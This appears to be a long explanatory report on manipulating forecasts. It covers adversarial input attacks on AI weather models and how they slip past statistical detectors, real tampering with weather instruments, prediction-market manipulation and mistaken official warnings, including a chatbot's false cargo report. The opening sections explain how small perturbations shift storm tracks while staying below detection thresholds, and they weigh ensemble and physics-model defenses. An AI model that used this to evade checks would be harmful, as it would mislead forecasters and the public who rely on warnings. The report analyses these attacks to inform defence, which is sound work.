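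Tampering with GraphCast's input produced 65% of the wanted tracks, and results depended heavily on how far the researchers tried to move the storm. For Hurricane Zeta, which struck the United States in 2020, they could erase the original track completely. When they tried to move it by an average of 755 km, the storm vanished from the forecast and did not reappear at the target. At 480 km, it followed the false track at first and then veered away. They succeeded at 240 km and 180 km. Modest shifts seem easier to produce than large ones, and forecasters are also least likely to question them, even though moving a landfall by 180 km can put a different city in the storm's path.

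These changes were large. The researchers let each altered value move by up to three standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical departure from the variable's average. In some altered maps, the values that describe the height of upper-air pressure levels were 7 to 8% above the highest in the researchers' records of 285 cyclones, so a simple range check would catch them.

By 2026 researchers had moved on to versions of these models built for daily forecasting. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, attacked Operational GraphCast on a fine grid, partly to create realistic examples of extreme storms for study. They could control cyclone tracks, but the altered forecasts had unrealistic, blurred patterns of temperature and wind. This might reveal an attack, but ordinary AI forecasts are also somewhat blurred, and Froelich and Engelke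 are trying to remove the blurring.

### Would anyone notice?

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a statistical check could detect their changes. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the normal amount of noise in the starting map never varies and that the defender knows it exactly. The check flagged any map with more noise than expected. It caught 3.07% of the false wind forecasts, 2.96% of the false temperature forecasts and 0.20% of the false rain forecasts. The older attack methods needed more noise, and the check caught them more than 95% of the time in all but one case. The researchers conclude that statistical detection won't work.

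That conclusion is too strong. The detection rates apply only to the smallest changes that made a forecast extreme. Changes at the noise limit, such as those that produced the 30.7 m/s winds, would be easier to catch. The check also measured only the average noise across the whole map, so it would miss changes ten times larger than the average limit if they were confined to 1% of the map. Checking each region separately might find them. The researchers suggest looking for physical inconsistencies, such as winds that do not fit the pressure pattern, but they warn that real extreme weather is unusual too, so a stricter check will also reject good data.

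The Cyc-Attack study illustrates that trade-off. Deng and colleagues built a detector that learns the usual patterns in weather maps and flags any map that fits them badly. At a setting that should flag 5% of genuine maps, it caught Cyc-Attack in three of ten test cases, and in eight after the researchers adjusted it using examples of the same attack. At a stricter setting that should flag only 1% of genuine maps, it caught none, even after the adjustment. A centre that ran two forecasts a day at the 5% setting could expect about 36 false flags a year, and staff who investigated every one and found nothing might stop looking carefully. A real attacker could also use a different method from the one the detector was adjusted to catch.

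Comparing a forecast with other forecasts may be a better check than statistics. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) distinguishes physically plausible changes to the atmosphere from changes that exploit flaws in a model. The atmosphere is sensitive to small differences, so some small changes to a starting map should alter a physics-based model's forecast as well as an AI model's. But if a change works only because of a flaw in one AI model, a physics-based model given the same altered map should produce a very different forecast. A 25-degree jump in two days from changes smaller than ordinary noise looks much more like a flaw in GenCast than like real atmospheric sensitivity. Imgrund and colleagues did not run their altered maps through a physics-based model or a second AI model, which would have been the most informative test.

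Models differ in how they handle errors. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) added the same level of random noise to the starting maps of six AI models. The forecasts from GraphCast and from AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, were badly distorted, while Microsoft's Aurora largely removed the noise and kept producing realistic weather. The noise was random and far stronger than the GenCast changes, so the experiment is weak evidence about which model would best resist a deliberate attack. It suggests, though, that changes tuned to one model may have much less effect on another. For a related reason, Mahendran and colleagues argue for combining several models, since an attacker would need changes that mislead most of them at once while staying within normal noise, and such changes may not exist.

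Imgrund and colleagues doubt that physics-based models are a sufficient check. They consider a centre that runs a physics-based model only when the AI predicts extreme weather. If an attacker removes a storm from the AI forecast, the centre does not run the check. This objection does not apply to a centre that always runs both kinds of model, as ECMWF does. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF made AIFS operational on 25 February 2025 and still produces physics-based forecasts. If Amphan disappeared from the AI forecast but stayed in the physics-based one, forecasters could see the disagreement without ordering a check.

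Their other objection is harder to answer. When AI and physics-based models disagree, forecasters have good reason to believe the AI model. AIFS beats ECMWF's physics-based model at most lead times and on most variables, and its forecasts are ready sooner. An AI model that correctly predicts a storm before other models do looks, for a day or two, just like a compromised one. As AI forecasts improve, forecasters will have less reason to doubt them when a physics-based model disagrees.

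Ensembles protect better against hiding a storm than against inventing one. Imgrund and colleagues judged their attack by the median of five GenCast runs. The median can show no cyclone even when two of the five runs do, and if a forecaster published that 40% probability, everyone who acts at 10% would still act. An attack has to remove a storm from almost every run to stop these people from acting, but adding a false storm to one run in ten is enough to make them act.

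Human forecasters add some protection. The US hurricane forecasters described earlier move their official track gradually even when a model jumps, so a single altered run would probably have a limited effect on it. This caution would help less if an attacker kept up a small shift for several days, because the model would look steady and the forecasters would gradually follow it.

### From a changed map to a changed satellite

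Researchers ran all of these experiments on their own computers. In the GenCast study, they changed the finished starting map after data assimilation, but a real attacker would have to change readings before it. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their tight noise limit makes up for the difference. But they derived that limit by dividing the total error among satellites, and did not put altered satellite data through an assimilation system. An operator who controls one satellite can change only the radiation readings along its path. Assimilation blends these with other readings that the operator does not control and may not know in advance. It is still unknown whether any set of altered readings would produce the map an attacker needs.

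Weather services issue new forecasts every few hours, each with fresh data, so if an attacker altered only one starting map, the false storm would probably disappear from the next forecast. To affect an evacuation, the attacker would have to keep tampering until officials had made their decision. Imgrund and colleagues point out that the frequent updates could also help an attacker, because each map builds on the last and small errors might accumulate. They tested neither possibility.

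The attack also requires full knowledge of the model, which is realistic for now because developers have published many of the leading weather models, including GenCast and GraphCast. Keeping a model secret would make an attack much harder. An outsider would have to learn by trial and error from a system that produces one forecast every 12 hours. Even 1,000 trials, few for this kind of attack, would take 500 days. An attacker might instead build a copy from the published forecasts, but that would also be slow.

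The most plausible attacker is a government or someone inside a satellite agency. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 American, 14 European and 3 Chinese satellites among those that feed the global system, and they consider deliberate manipulation by an operator more worrying than a break-in. Mahendran and colleagues, whose white paper ECMWF published in February 2026, agree that a state could tamper with its own weather satellites when tensions are rising. They write that other attackers would usually have to breach the instruments, the transmissions or the software centres. They consider it impractical to corrupt historical training data, because that data is well documented and changes would affect only future models.

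Mahendran and colleagues know of no such attack on a working forecasting system, and they call the worst case, a missed disaster caused by foreign tampering, very unlikely. The technical obstacles make that judgement reasonable. The lack of known cases supports it less, because these attacks look like ordinary noise, a service whose forecast failed would probably blame the model or the weather first, and AI models have been in official use for only a short time. The researchers work for the technology company Eviden, under a contract with ECMWF, and the opinions in the paper are their own. Tampering with a weather instrument can be much simpler, as the suspected interference with temperature sensors at a Paris airport suggests, but that case seems to have been about winning bets on the temperature, not changing a forecast.

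### Forecasting straight from the instruments

ECMWF is testing a system called AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), which predicts future weather directly from satellite and other readings, without the starting map, or analysis. In November 2026 ECMWF announced that it was starting to run the system in real time, to show that such forecasts can capture major weather events.

Leaving out data assimilation would remove a filter. In the earlier example, assimilation weighed a false reading against a short-range forecast and nine accurate readings, so an error of five degrees moved the map by less than 0.4 °C. A model that forecasts directly from observations receives the full five-degree error, and how much it relies on that reading depends on its training. It may have learned to discount readings that disagree with their neighbours, since faulty instruments are common in the historical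 record. But those faults were accidental, so this training may not protect it against readings chosen to mislead it. A centre could still reject suspicious readings before they reach the model, but it would lose the comparison with a physics-based forecast unless it kept that check.

Direct forecasting would also remove an obstacle for attackers. At present, an attacker who has worked out which changes to the starting map would produce a false storm still has to find satellite readings that lead to those changes. Imgrund and colleagues point out that in a fully AI-based system, the attacker could use the same calculation to find the changes to the readings directly. The attack would then no longer depend on their main assumption, that an attacker can control the map.

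Direct forecasting would also help defenders. Researchers can estimate which inputs contributed most to a forecast. In today's models, those inputs are values on the starting map, which assimilation has already blended from many sources. Mahendran and colleagues expect that direct forecasting would let researchers trace a forecast to individual observations. A forecaster surprised by a cyclone that suddenly appeared in a forecast could then check whether the prediction depended on a single satellite. They caution that attackers can manipulate such explanations too.

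## Who has tampered with predictions, or with the data behind them?

The tampering discovered so far is much cruder than the laboratory attacks on AI weather models. For example, two Colorado ranchers blocked rain gauges with silicone and farm equipment, and somebody extended the forecast on a hurricane map with a marker pen. These people altered measurements or a published forecast without changing the forecasting model.

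### A thermometer in Paris

In a prediction market, people bet on future events by buying and selling shares. A "yes" share usually pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to profit on average by buying at 30 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the price serves as a rough forecast, with 30 cents corresponding to a chance of about 30%. After the event, the site checks a source named in its rules to decide who gets paid.

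Polymarket, one of the largest of these sites, runs daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled them using readings from a single station that the French weather service, Météo-France, operates at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the readings jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, and each jump set the day's recorded high. On 15 April the reading had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. The humidity reading also fell sharply at about the same time.

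On 6 April most traders expected a high of 18 °C, but Euronews (2026) reported that one user bet heavily on more than 21 °C and made almost €30,000. On 15 April, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a trader staked $119 on a high above 18 °C and made a $21,398 profit. Shares that pay $1 each must therefore have cost about half a cent, so the price implied a chance of roughly 1 in 180. The stake was 20 times the trader's usual one, and the trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

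The suspected tampering altered a measurement rather than a forecast. Traders who bet on 18 °C for 15 April lost even though they had predicted the weather correctly. Data assimilation would probably have given little weight to a single thermometer with unusual readings, but the bet depended on that thermometer alone, so a few minutes of false readings could change the result.

Outsiders were among the first to notice. Traders and independent meteorologists questioned the readings on a French weather forum. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies insurance that pays out when certain weather conditions occur at the airport, reported the data to Météo-France. He warned that pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump. A burst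 of warm, dry wind would probably have reached those stations too. A small heat source beside the sensor would explain both the jump and the drop in humidity, because warming air lowers its relative humidity.

After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data-processing system. On 19 April Polymarket began settling its Paris bets with readings from Le Bourget, another airport near the city. (Euronews gives that date for the second spike, probably by mistake.) Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) found no sign that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings.

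The hairdryer explanation for the temperature readings at Paris CDG is a guess from online forums, where others suggested a lighter. The headline of Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* attributes it to the weather service, but the service's statement mentions only "physical findings on one of our instruments". The article also quotes Sébastien Brana of the weather association Infoclimat, who said work on the station's shelter had caused the odd readings. If he meant maintenance, at least one spike may have an innocent explanation, although maintenance would not explain the well-timed bets.

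Police had announced no suspect by late April, and no outcome of the investigation appears to be public. In July France ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. Lellouche (2026), in *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information*, describes the order as part of a campaign against illegal betting. He objects that it also cuts off live forecasts that news media around the world use.

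### Cake pans over rain gauges

Gamblers have interfered with weather records for at least 150 years. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska cites an 1871 report of speculators who stopped up pipes to win bets on rainfall. By the 1920s, betting syndicates in American cities were running lotteries on the official temperatures that newspapers printed. Gamblers in St. Louis and elsewhere offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record, and some altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to newspaper offices. The Weather Bureau asked newspapers to refuse any report with erasures. Its chief kept publishing temperatures despite the gambling because the public needed them.

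American farmers can now buy insurance that works much like a bet on rainfall. The Colorado Sun (2024) describes a policy for grazing land that pays according to measured rain, whether or not the grass grows. The government divides the land into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four reliable weather stations. The farmer chooses two months and a cutoff, such as 80% of the long-term average, and the policy pays if less rain than that falls. A premium of about $200 buys cover of up to $2,000, and the government pays roughly half the premium.

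Because the cutoff is fixed, a single gauge can determine whether policies pay. Suppose the long-term average for two months is 4 inches, so a policy with an 80% cutoff pays if rainfall is below 3.2 inches. If 3.6 inches falls on all four gauges, nobody with that cutoff should receive anything. But if someone covers one gauge completely, a simple average of the four drops to 2.7 inches, and every policy in the square with that cutoff pays.

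Two ranchers from Springfield, Colorado, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, exploited this. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, members of their conspiracy tampered with gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. They covered gauges with agricultural equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets that collect the rain. Jagers's son covered the Springfield gauge with a cake pan, and when he found the pan gone after the storm, he assumed someone had noticed. By the end of June 2017 the conspirators had collected about $3 million. Other farmers in the same squares may have received money for a drought they did not know was fake.

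Weather service staff in Pueblo had noticed storms passing over gauges that recorded nothing, and more than a dozen repair requests arrived that spring. They suspected faulty equipment at first. Jennifer Stark, who ran the office, told the Sun that it hadn't occurred to her or her staff that people were responsible. Fraud investigators at the Department of Agriculture had seen warning signs in the insurance claims, and they contacted her early in 2017. The two agencies' combined evidence pointed to fraud, though neither agency's evidence was conclusive alone.

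It took another seven years to punish the ranchers. Mark Fox, a farmhand who had covered gauges for Esch, extorted money from him in return for silence. In 2020 Fox became the official whistleblower in a civil suit. He claimed that the tampering dated back to at least 2010, which would mean false readings had gone into the official rainfall record for years before anyone became suspicious. Time limits on prosecution kept the government from pursuing many of the earlier years. Esch and Jagers agreed to pay over $6.5 million in settlements and restitution. Esch went to prison for two months and Jagers for six. Fox died before the case ended, and his estate was due about $500,000 of the money recovered.

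### Buying a different probability

In a prediction market, a manipulator can also alter the forecast itself by buying shares until the price shows the desired probability. More people now see these prices. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, August 2026) reported that odds from Kalshi, another large prediction market, would appear in The Weather Channel's app and on weather.com. Trading in Kalshi's climate and weather markets was on course to reach $1.1 billion a year. In return, The Weather Company supplies data to verify results, which Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) describes as a way to strengthen the evidence Kalshi uses to settle contracts. Gil calls weather bets much harder for insiders to exploit because people have little control over the weather, but the Paris case suggests that controlling a thermometer may be enough.

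Economists have mostly argued that such manipulation cannot last, because if someone pushes a price too high, other traders can profit by betting against it, which brings it back down. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a site with thousands of small markets. Its users traded in a currency convertible into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. The researchers randomly sorted 817 markets into three groups. With a single trade in each market, they raised the price by five percentage points in one group and lowered it by five in another. They left the third group alone.

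| Time since the trade | Gap between the raised and lowered groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | none |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The trades were cheap. An automated market maker sets Manifold's prices by holding a stock of *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares and quoting a price of *n*/(*n* + *y*). In the simplest case, when someone spends *x* units on "yes", it adds *x* shares of each kind to its stock and then hands over *q* "yes" shares, so that the product of the two stocks stays the same:

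(*y* + *x* − *q*)(*n* + *x*) = *yn*.

Suppose the stock is 1,000 of each, so the price is 50%. A buyer who pushes the price to 55% spends about 106 units and gets 201 shares. If the event really has a 50% chance, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the false forecast costs the buyer only about 5 units. In the experiment, no five-point push could cost more than 200 units, or $2, before subtracting the value of the shares.

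In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, other traders do not fully reverse the push for two reasons. First, those who disagree with the new price have limited money and dislike risk, so they bet only moderately against it. In simulations with 11 traders who held widely different beliefs, the price recovered only about 40% of the way. Second, traders may treat the price as information. The model replaces a trader's belief *π* with *λp* + (1 − *λ*)*π*, where *p* is the market price and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how far the trader defers to it. If *λ* is 1, everyone believes the false price and it never recovers.

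The experiment fits that account, though not conclusively. When the same question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, giving traders a second opinion, 47% of the push disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in other markets. Only about 9% of the markets had such a duplicate, so the difference could be due to chance. Recovery was also faster in markets with more traders, where 33% of the push disappeared, compared with 17% in those with fewer. But even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the push remained after a week.

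A smaller follow-up used 110 markets that traded in a currency users could exchange for dollars. The researchers moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap seemed to close faster than before, but prices in the markets they had pushed up stayed higher on average over the following six days.

These were small markets, with 27 traders on average in the main experiment, and the researchers left out any that would have cost more than $2 to move. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the large markets whose odds newspapers quote would recover more slowly, because other traders would have to spend more to reverse a large trade and might take it as a sign of inside knowledge. Nobody has tested this, and large markets might instead recover much faster. The economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them some 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds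 vanished within about 20 minutes. But his bettors had seen many similar races, and the results came quickly.

A large trade that moves the odds is not always manipulation. In October 2024, about $30 million in bets on Donald Trump raised his chances on Polymarket, and many commentators suspected a political motive. The French trader behind the bets said he simply thought the polls were wrong, and Trump won. In October, nobody could have told from the price alone whether the bets reflected an honest opinion or an attempt to create momentum.

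Manipulators may also target the information that traders rely on. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) describes a stunt involving fake polls in the months before the 2026 congressional elections. The stunt may not have been an attempt to rig the markets, but it added to fears that someone would try. Traders can also pressure the sources that decide a bet. According to Insurance Journal, an Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes near Jerusalem.

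### A marker line on a hurricane map

The best-known political case began on 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the south-eastern United States. President Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit much harder than expected. By then, the official forecast showed the storm staying well to the east. Worried people contacted the National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, which announced about twenty minutes after Trump's message that the state would see no impacts from Dorian.

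On 4 September Trump displayed a National Hurricane Center map from 29 August in the Oval Office. Somebody had used a black marker to extend the cone, the area where the storm's centre will probably travel, into Alabama. Reporters noticed the hand-drawn line at once, and the map was six days old, so it can't have misled many people about the storm.

The official response was more serious. On 6 September the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, published an unsigned statement backing the president's mistaken claim. NOAA criticised the Birmingham office for speaking in absolute terms. The criticism had a narrow basis in fact, because earlier forecasts had given parts of Alabama a small chance of tropical-storm winds. But the Birmingham forecasters had been right, and their own agency was telling the public, in the middle of the hurricane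 season, that they had been wrong.

After complaints from its acting chief scientist and others, NOAA asked an independent body, the National Academy of Public Administration, to investigate. In 2020 the academy's panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director, Julie Kay Roberts, had violated NOAA's scientific integrity policy. It judged that they had done so intentionally, knowingly or in reckless disregard of the policy, partly because they had not consulted the Birmingham forecasters about the statement. The inspector general of the Commerce Department, to which NOAA belongs, found that the department had led the process behind the statement and given NOAA too little say. The Senate confirmed Jacobs as head of NOAA in 2025.

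The calls to the Birmingham office show that a president can make people worry about a hurricane within minutes. Nobody measured whether people in Alabama prepared for a storm that wasn't coming, or trusted the office less afterwards.

### Climate scores on house listings

Another way to change what people learn from predictions is to stop showing them. In 2024 Zillow, the largest American property site, began to display scores from the company First Street for each home's risk of flood, fire, wind, heat and poor air quality. In November 2025, after complaints from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which runs a large database of homes for sale, Zillow removed the scores from its listings and left a link to First Street's website. There is no evidence that anyone falsified a score, and First Street and the listing service disagree about the scores' accuracy and their effect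 on sales.

The listing service said it became suspicious when it saw whole neighbourhoods given a 50% chance of flooding within a year, though they had not flooded for 40 to 50 years. If the chance had been 50% in each of those years, 40 dry years in a row would have been practically impossible. So either the scores were badly wrong, the risk had risen sharply, or small floods had gone unrecorded. Independent research also casts doubt on First Street's flood data. *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management* (Schubert, Mach and Sanders, 2024) compared the data for Los Angeles with a local model that includes the drainage system. The two had only about a one-in-four chance of agreeing on which properties were at risk.

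First Street replies that its methods have passed peer review, and that hiding a risk only means buyers find out about it after they have paid. It also says its maps had rated more than 90% of the homes that burned in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 as being at severe or extreme risk. That hit rate is high, but working out how many false alarms the maps produce would also require the number of homes that had the same rating and did not burn.

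Listing services and First Street are both right that flood scores matter. The property site Redfin randomly chose which of 17.5 million users would see First Street's scores, and the scores changed which homes people looked at, bid on and bought. An accurate score can keep a family out of a house that will flood, but a wrong one can cost the seller money, and the seller has little chance of disproving a probability for one house. Both sides also have money at stake, since listing services work for agents who want to close sales and First Street sells its data.

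Schubert and colleagues found that the two flood models also disagreed about entire municipalities, where their estimates of the people and property exposed differed by a factor of between 4 and 18. Scores for whole districts, like those Perdomo suggested for Wisconsin's schools, may therefore not be a fair compromise. Zillow could have kept the scores and shown how uncertain they are. By removing them, it also gave less information to buyers in places that really are dangerous.

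### What the people involved wanted

The aim in Colorado, and probably in Paris, was to collect a payment that depended on a measurement crossing a fixed threshold. Neither scheme needed the public to believe anything, and both worked best if nobody noticed. The NOAA statement protected a politician from embarrassment, and the complaint about Zillow's scores came from an organisation whose members lose sales when a listing looks risky. None of these people seems to have falsified a prediction to make a large population do something, such as leave a town or stay away from the polls.

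The way cases come to light may explain part of this. A winning bet or an insurance claim leaves a record tied to a name or account that investigators can compare with the suspicious reading. Someone who shifted a forecast slightly to influence an evacuation or an election might leave no payment to trace. Even in Colorado, where the damage was obvious, the weather service at first blamed its equipment.

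Nobody appears to have documented a deliberately falsified forecast from an AI weather model in official use. The nearest known case of someone fooling a widely used automated prediction system involved traffic. In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a handcart containing 99 smartphones through the city. Google Maps, which estimates traffic partly from the movement of phones, showed the nearly empty streets as jammed. Weckert could do this without knowing how Google's model worked, because he only needed enough phones moving slowly in the same place. Any driver who followed the map would have avoided a clear road.

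## What happened when trusted warnings were wrong?

The best evidence of how a falsified warning would affect a whole population comes from warnings that were wrong by accident. In 2018 an official in Hawaii sent a missile alert by mistake. In 2025 faulty equipment set off an earthquake alert in Nevada. In 2026 American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. The opposite error, wrongly reassuring someone who asks about the danger during a real emergency, is harder to notice.

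### Hawaii's missile alert

At 8:07 on the morning of Saturday 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received an official alert that a ballistic missile was heading for the islands. The message urged people to seek shelter at once and ended "This is not a drill." Television and radio stations carried it too. North Korea had tested long-range missiles the year before, and the state had recently begun testing its attack sirens again, so people had reason to believe the alert.

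The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks, found that a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had started an unannounced drill during a shift change. Posing as the military's Pacific command, the supervisor played a recording to the officers on duty. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the line "this is not a drill", which belonged in the script for a real attack. Other officers understood that it was a drill, but one said afterwards that he had believed a missile was coming. He chose the template for a live alert and clicked yes when prompted to confirm. Nobody else had to approve the message, and no AI was involved.

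Officials learned within about three minutes that the alert was false. The governor knew by 8:09, and about a minute later Pacific Command confirmed that nobody had launched a missile. But the agency had a prepared message for a missile attack and none for retracting it. Staff cancelled the alert within a few minutes, which stopped further broadcasts but sent nothing to the phones that had already received it. They posted a denial on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor passed it on at 8:24, and later explained that he had not known his Twitter password. The correction reached phones at 8:45, about 35 minutes after officials discovered the error.

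Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later sorted thousands of Twitter posts from that morning. Before the correction, people mostly passed the warning on, tried to find out whether it was true and described their fear. Afterwards, many complained that they had not known how to protect themselves, or said they no longer trusted the authorities.

A cruder measure of behaviour came from Pornhub, which published its traffic from Hawaii. Traffic was 77% below the level of a normal Saturday at 8:23 and 48% above it at 9:01. These figures cannot show whether anyone took shelter, but the drop suggests that most of the site's usual visitors had stopped what they were doing within about a quarter of an hour of the alert, and that the denial on social media had not yet reached them.

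### An earthquake that never happened

ShakeAlert, an automated system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), warns people on the West Coast that shaking is coming. It works because phone messages travel faster than earthquake waves. When stations near the epicentre detect the first waves, software estimates the earthquake's location and size, and phones farther away can sound an alert a few seconds before the strong shaking arrives. That leaves no time for a person to review the alert.

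Shortly after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The system's automatic summary, ShakeAlert (2025), predicted moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds after the first message, and light shaking in Reno after about 12 seconds and in South Lake Tahoe after about 15. Phone alerts told people to drop and hold on to something sturdy, but none of the predicted shaking occurred.

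The alert went out as a Wireless Emergency Alert, through an earthquake app called MyShake, and through phones' operating systems. Wireless Emergency Alerts go only to areas where ShakeAlert predicts at least light shaking, and it predicted less than that in Sacramento. Yet *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* (Fang, 2025) reported that phones also sounded in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed epicentre. Those distant messages probably came mostly from the app and the operating systems, which also warn of weaker shaking. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California* noted that nobody could immediately say how many phones had received the alert.

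The preliminary findings, in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), trace the alert to five seismometers near the border between California and Nevada:

- Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres.
- A fourth malfunctioned.
- The fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise. This is common in such places, though the noise is rarely strong enough to matter.

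The software interpreted the five signals as one earthquake. It has safeguards meant to stop false alerts from this kind of signal, but USGS concedes that they were insufficient. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) quotes two scientists on what went wrong. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station played a part. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps run ShakeAlert, said the system should have thrown the bad data away.

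Agreement between several stations is good protection only if they fail independently. Suppose each of five stations has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at a particular moment. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that all five go wrong together is one in a million billion. But if a single communications fault, also with a one in 1,000 chance, can corrupt three stations at once, all five will go wrong when that fault coincides with faults at the other two. The chance of that is one in a billion, a million times higher. These figures are invented, but three of the five stations in Nevada did fail through their communications.

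ShakeAlert's detection software does not appear to use machine learning. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) names its three algorithms. EPIC looks for sudden jumps in the signal at several stations, FinDer compares the pattern of strong shaking with stored templates, and GFAST-PGD uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved. All three use rules and formulas that seismologists wrote. The AI Incident Database includes the false alert as *Incident 1303* but describes the system only as automated. The false alert is therefore evidence about fast automatic warnings in general. A system that learned its detection rules could have done better or worse.

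USGS cancelled the alert within several minutes. It posted on X that there had been no earthquake (2 News Nevada, 2025). People near the supposed epicentre could already tell, and police there reported no shaking, according to Coast FM's *'Drop and cover' earthquake alert turns out to be false alarm* (2025). The absence of shaking proved little in San Francisco, where a real earthquake of that size in Nevada might have been too faint to feel. Operators then disconnected some of the Nevada stations while they investigated.

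People had good reason to believe the alert. Graff reports that Lux called it the first mistaken warning since ShakeAlert began issuing them in October 2019. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told the broadcaster KQED that the system had sometimes alerted too many people, but never when there was no earthquake. The system had also performed well a year earlier, when a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck the same area. The automatic summary of that earthquake, ShakeAlert (2024), shows a first message 16 seconds after the quake began, with the right magnitude and a location about three miles off.

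The false alert soon became a political issue. Governor Gavin Newsom of California linked it to federal layoffs, and the Interior Department, the parent agency of USGS, replied that the cause was purely technical. Five members of Congress wrote to ask USGS whether it was considering further verification (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry*, 2025). More verification would delay warnings. If the earthquake had been real and the software had waited another ten seconds for more stations to report, the shaking would have reached people in Carson City before the warning did.

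### A report on a ship's cargo

Military commanders act on predictions that most people never see, such as intelligence reports on what a ship is probably carrying. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false report of this kind came close to causing a clash with China. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

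According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

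Officials did not examine the report more closely until shortly before the operation. They found that the analyst had produced it with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. It is unknown what made them look or how much time passed between the report's circulation and their discovery. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government.

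Some summaries are unclear about who made which mistake. The introductory line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, but the article itself blames the chatbot. According to CNN, the chatbot made the factual error. The analyst apparently accepted its answer without checking it against the underlying intelligence, then put it in a format that readers were used to trusting. That second step probably did more to get planes launched, since a commander who read the same claim in a chat window would presumably have asked where it came from. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, also suggests that the familiar format made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence work.

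The military bears some of the responsibility too. Ornedo (2026) reports in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that, according to CNN's sources, different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying their output, and one source said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

That remark describes AI's part well, because analysts can also reach a bad idea without AI. In 1993 American officials insisted that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. In 2026 the chatbot supplied a mistaken conclusion and AI helped write it up, so one analyst could produce a finished report that might once have involved several people. It is unclear whether anyone else reviewed the report before it circulated.

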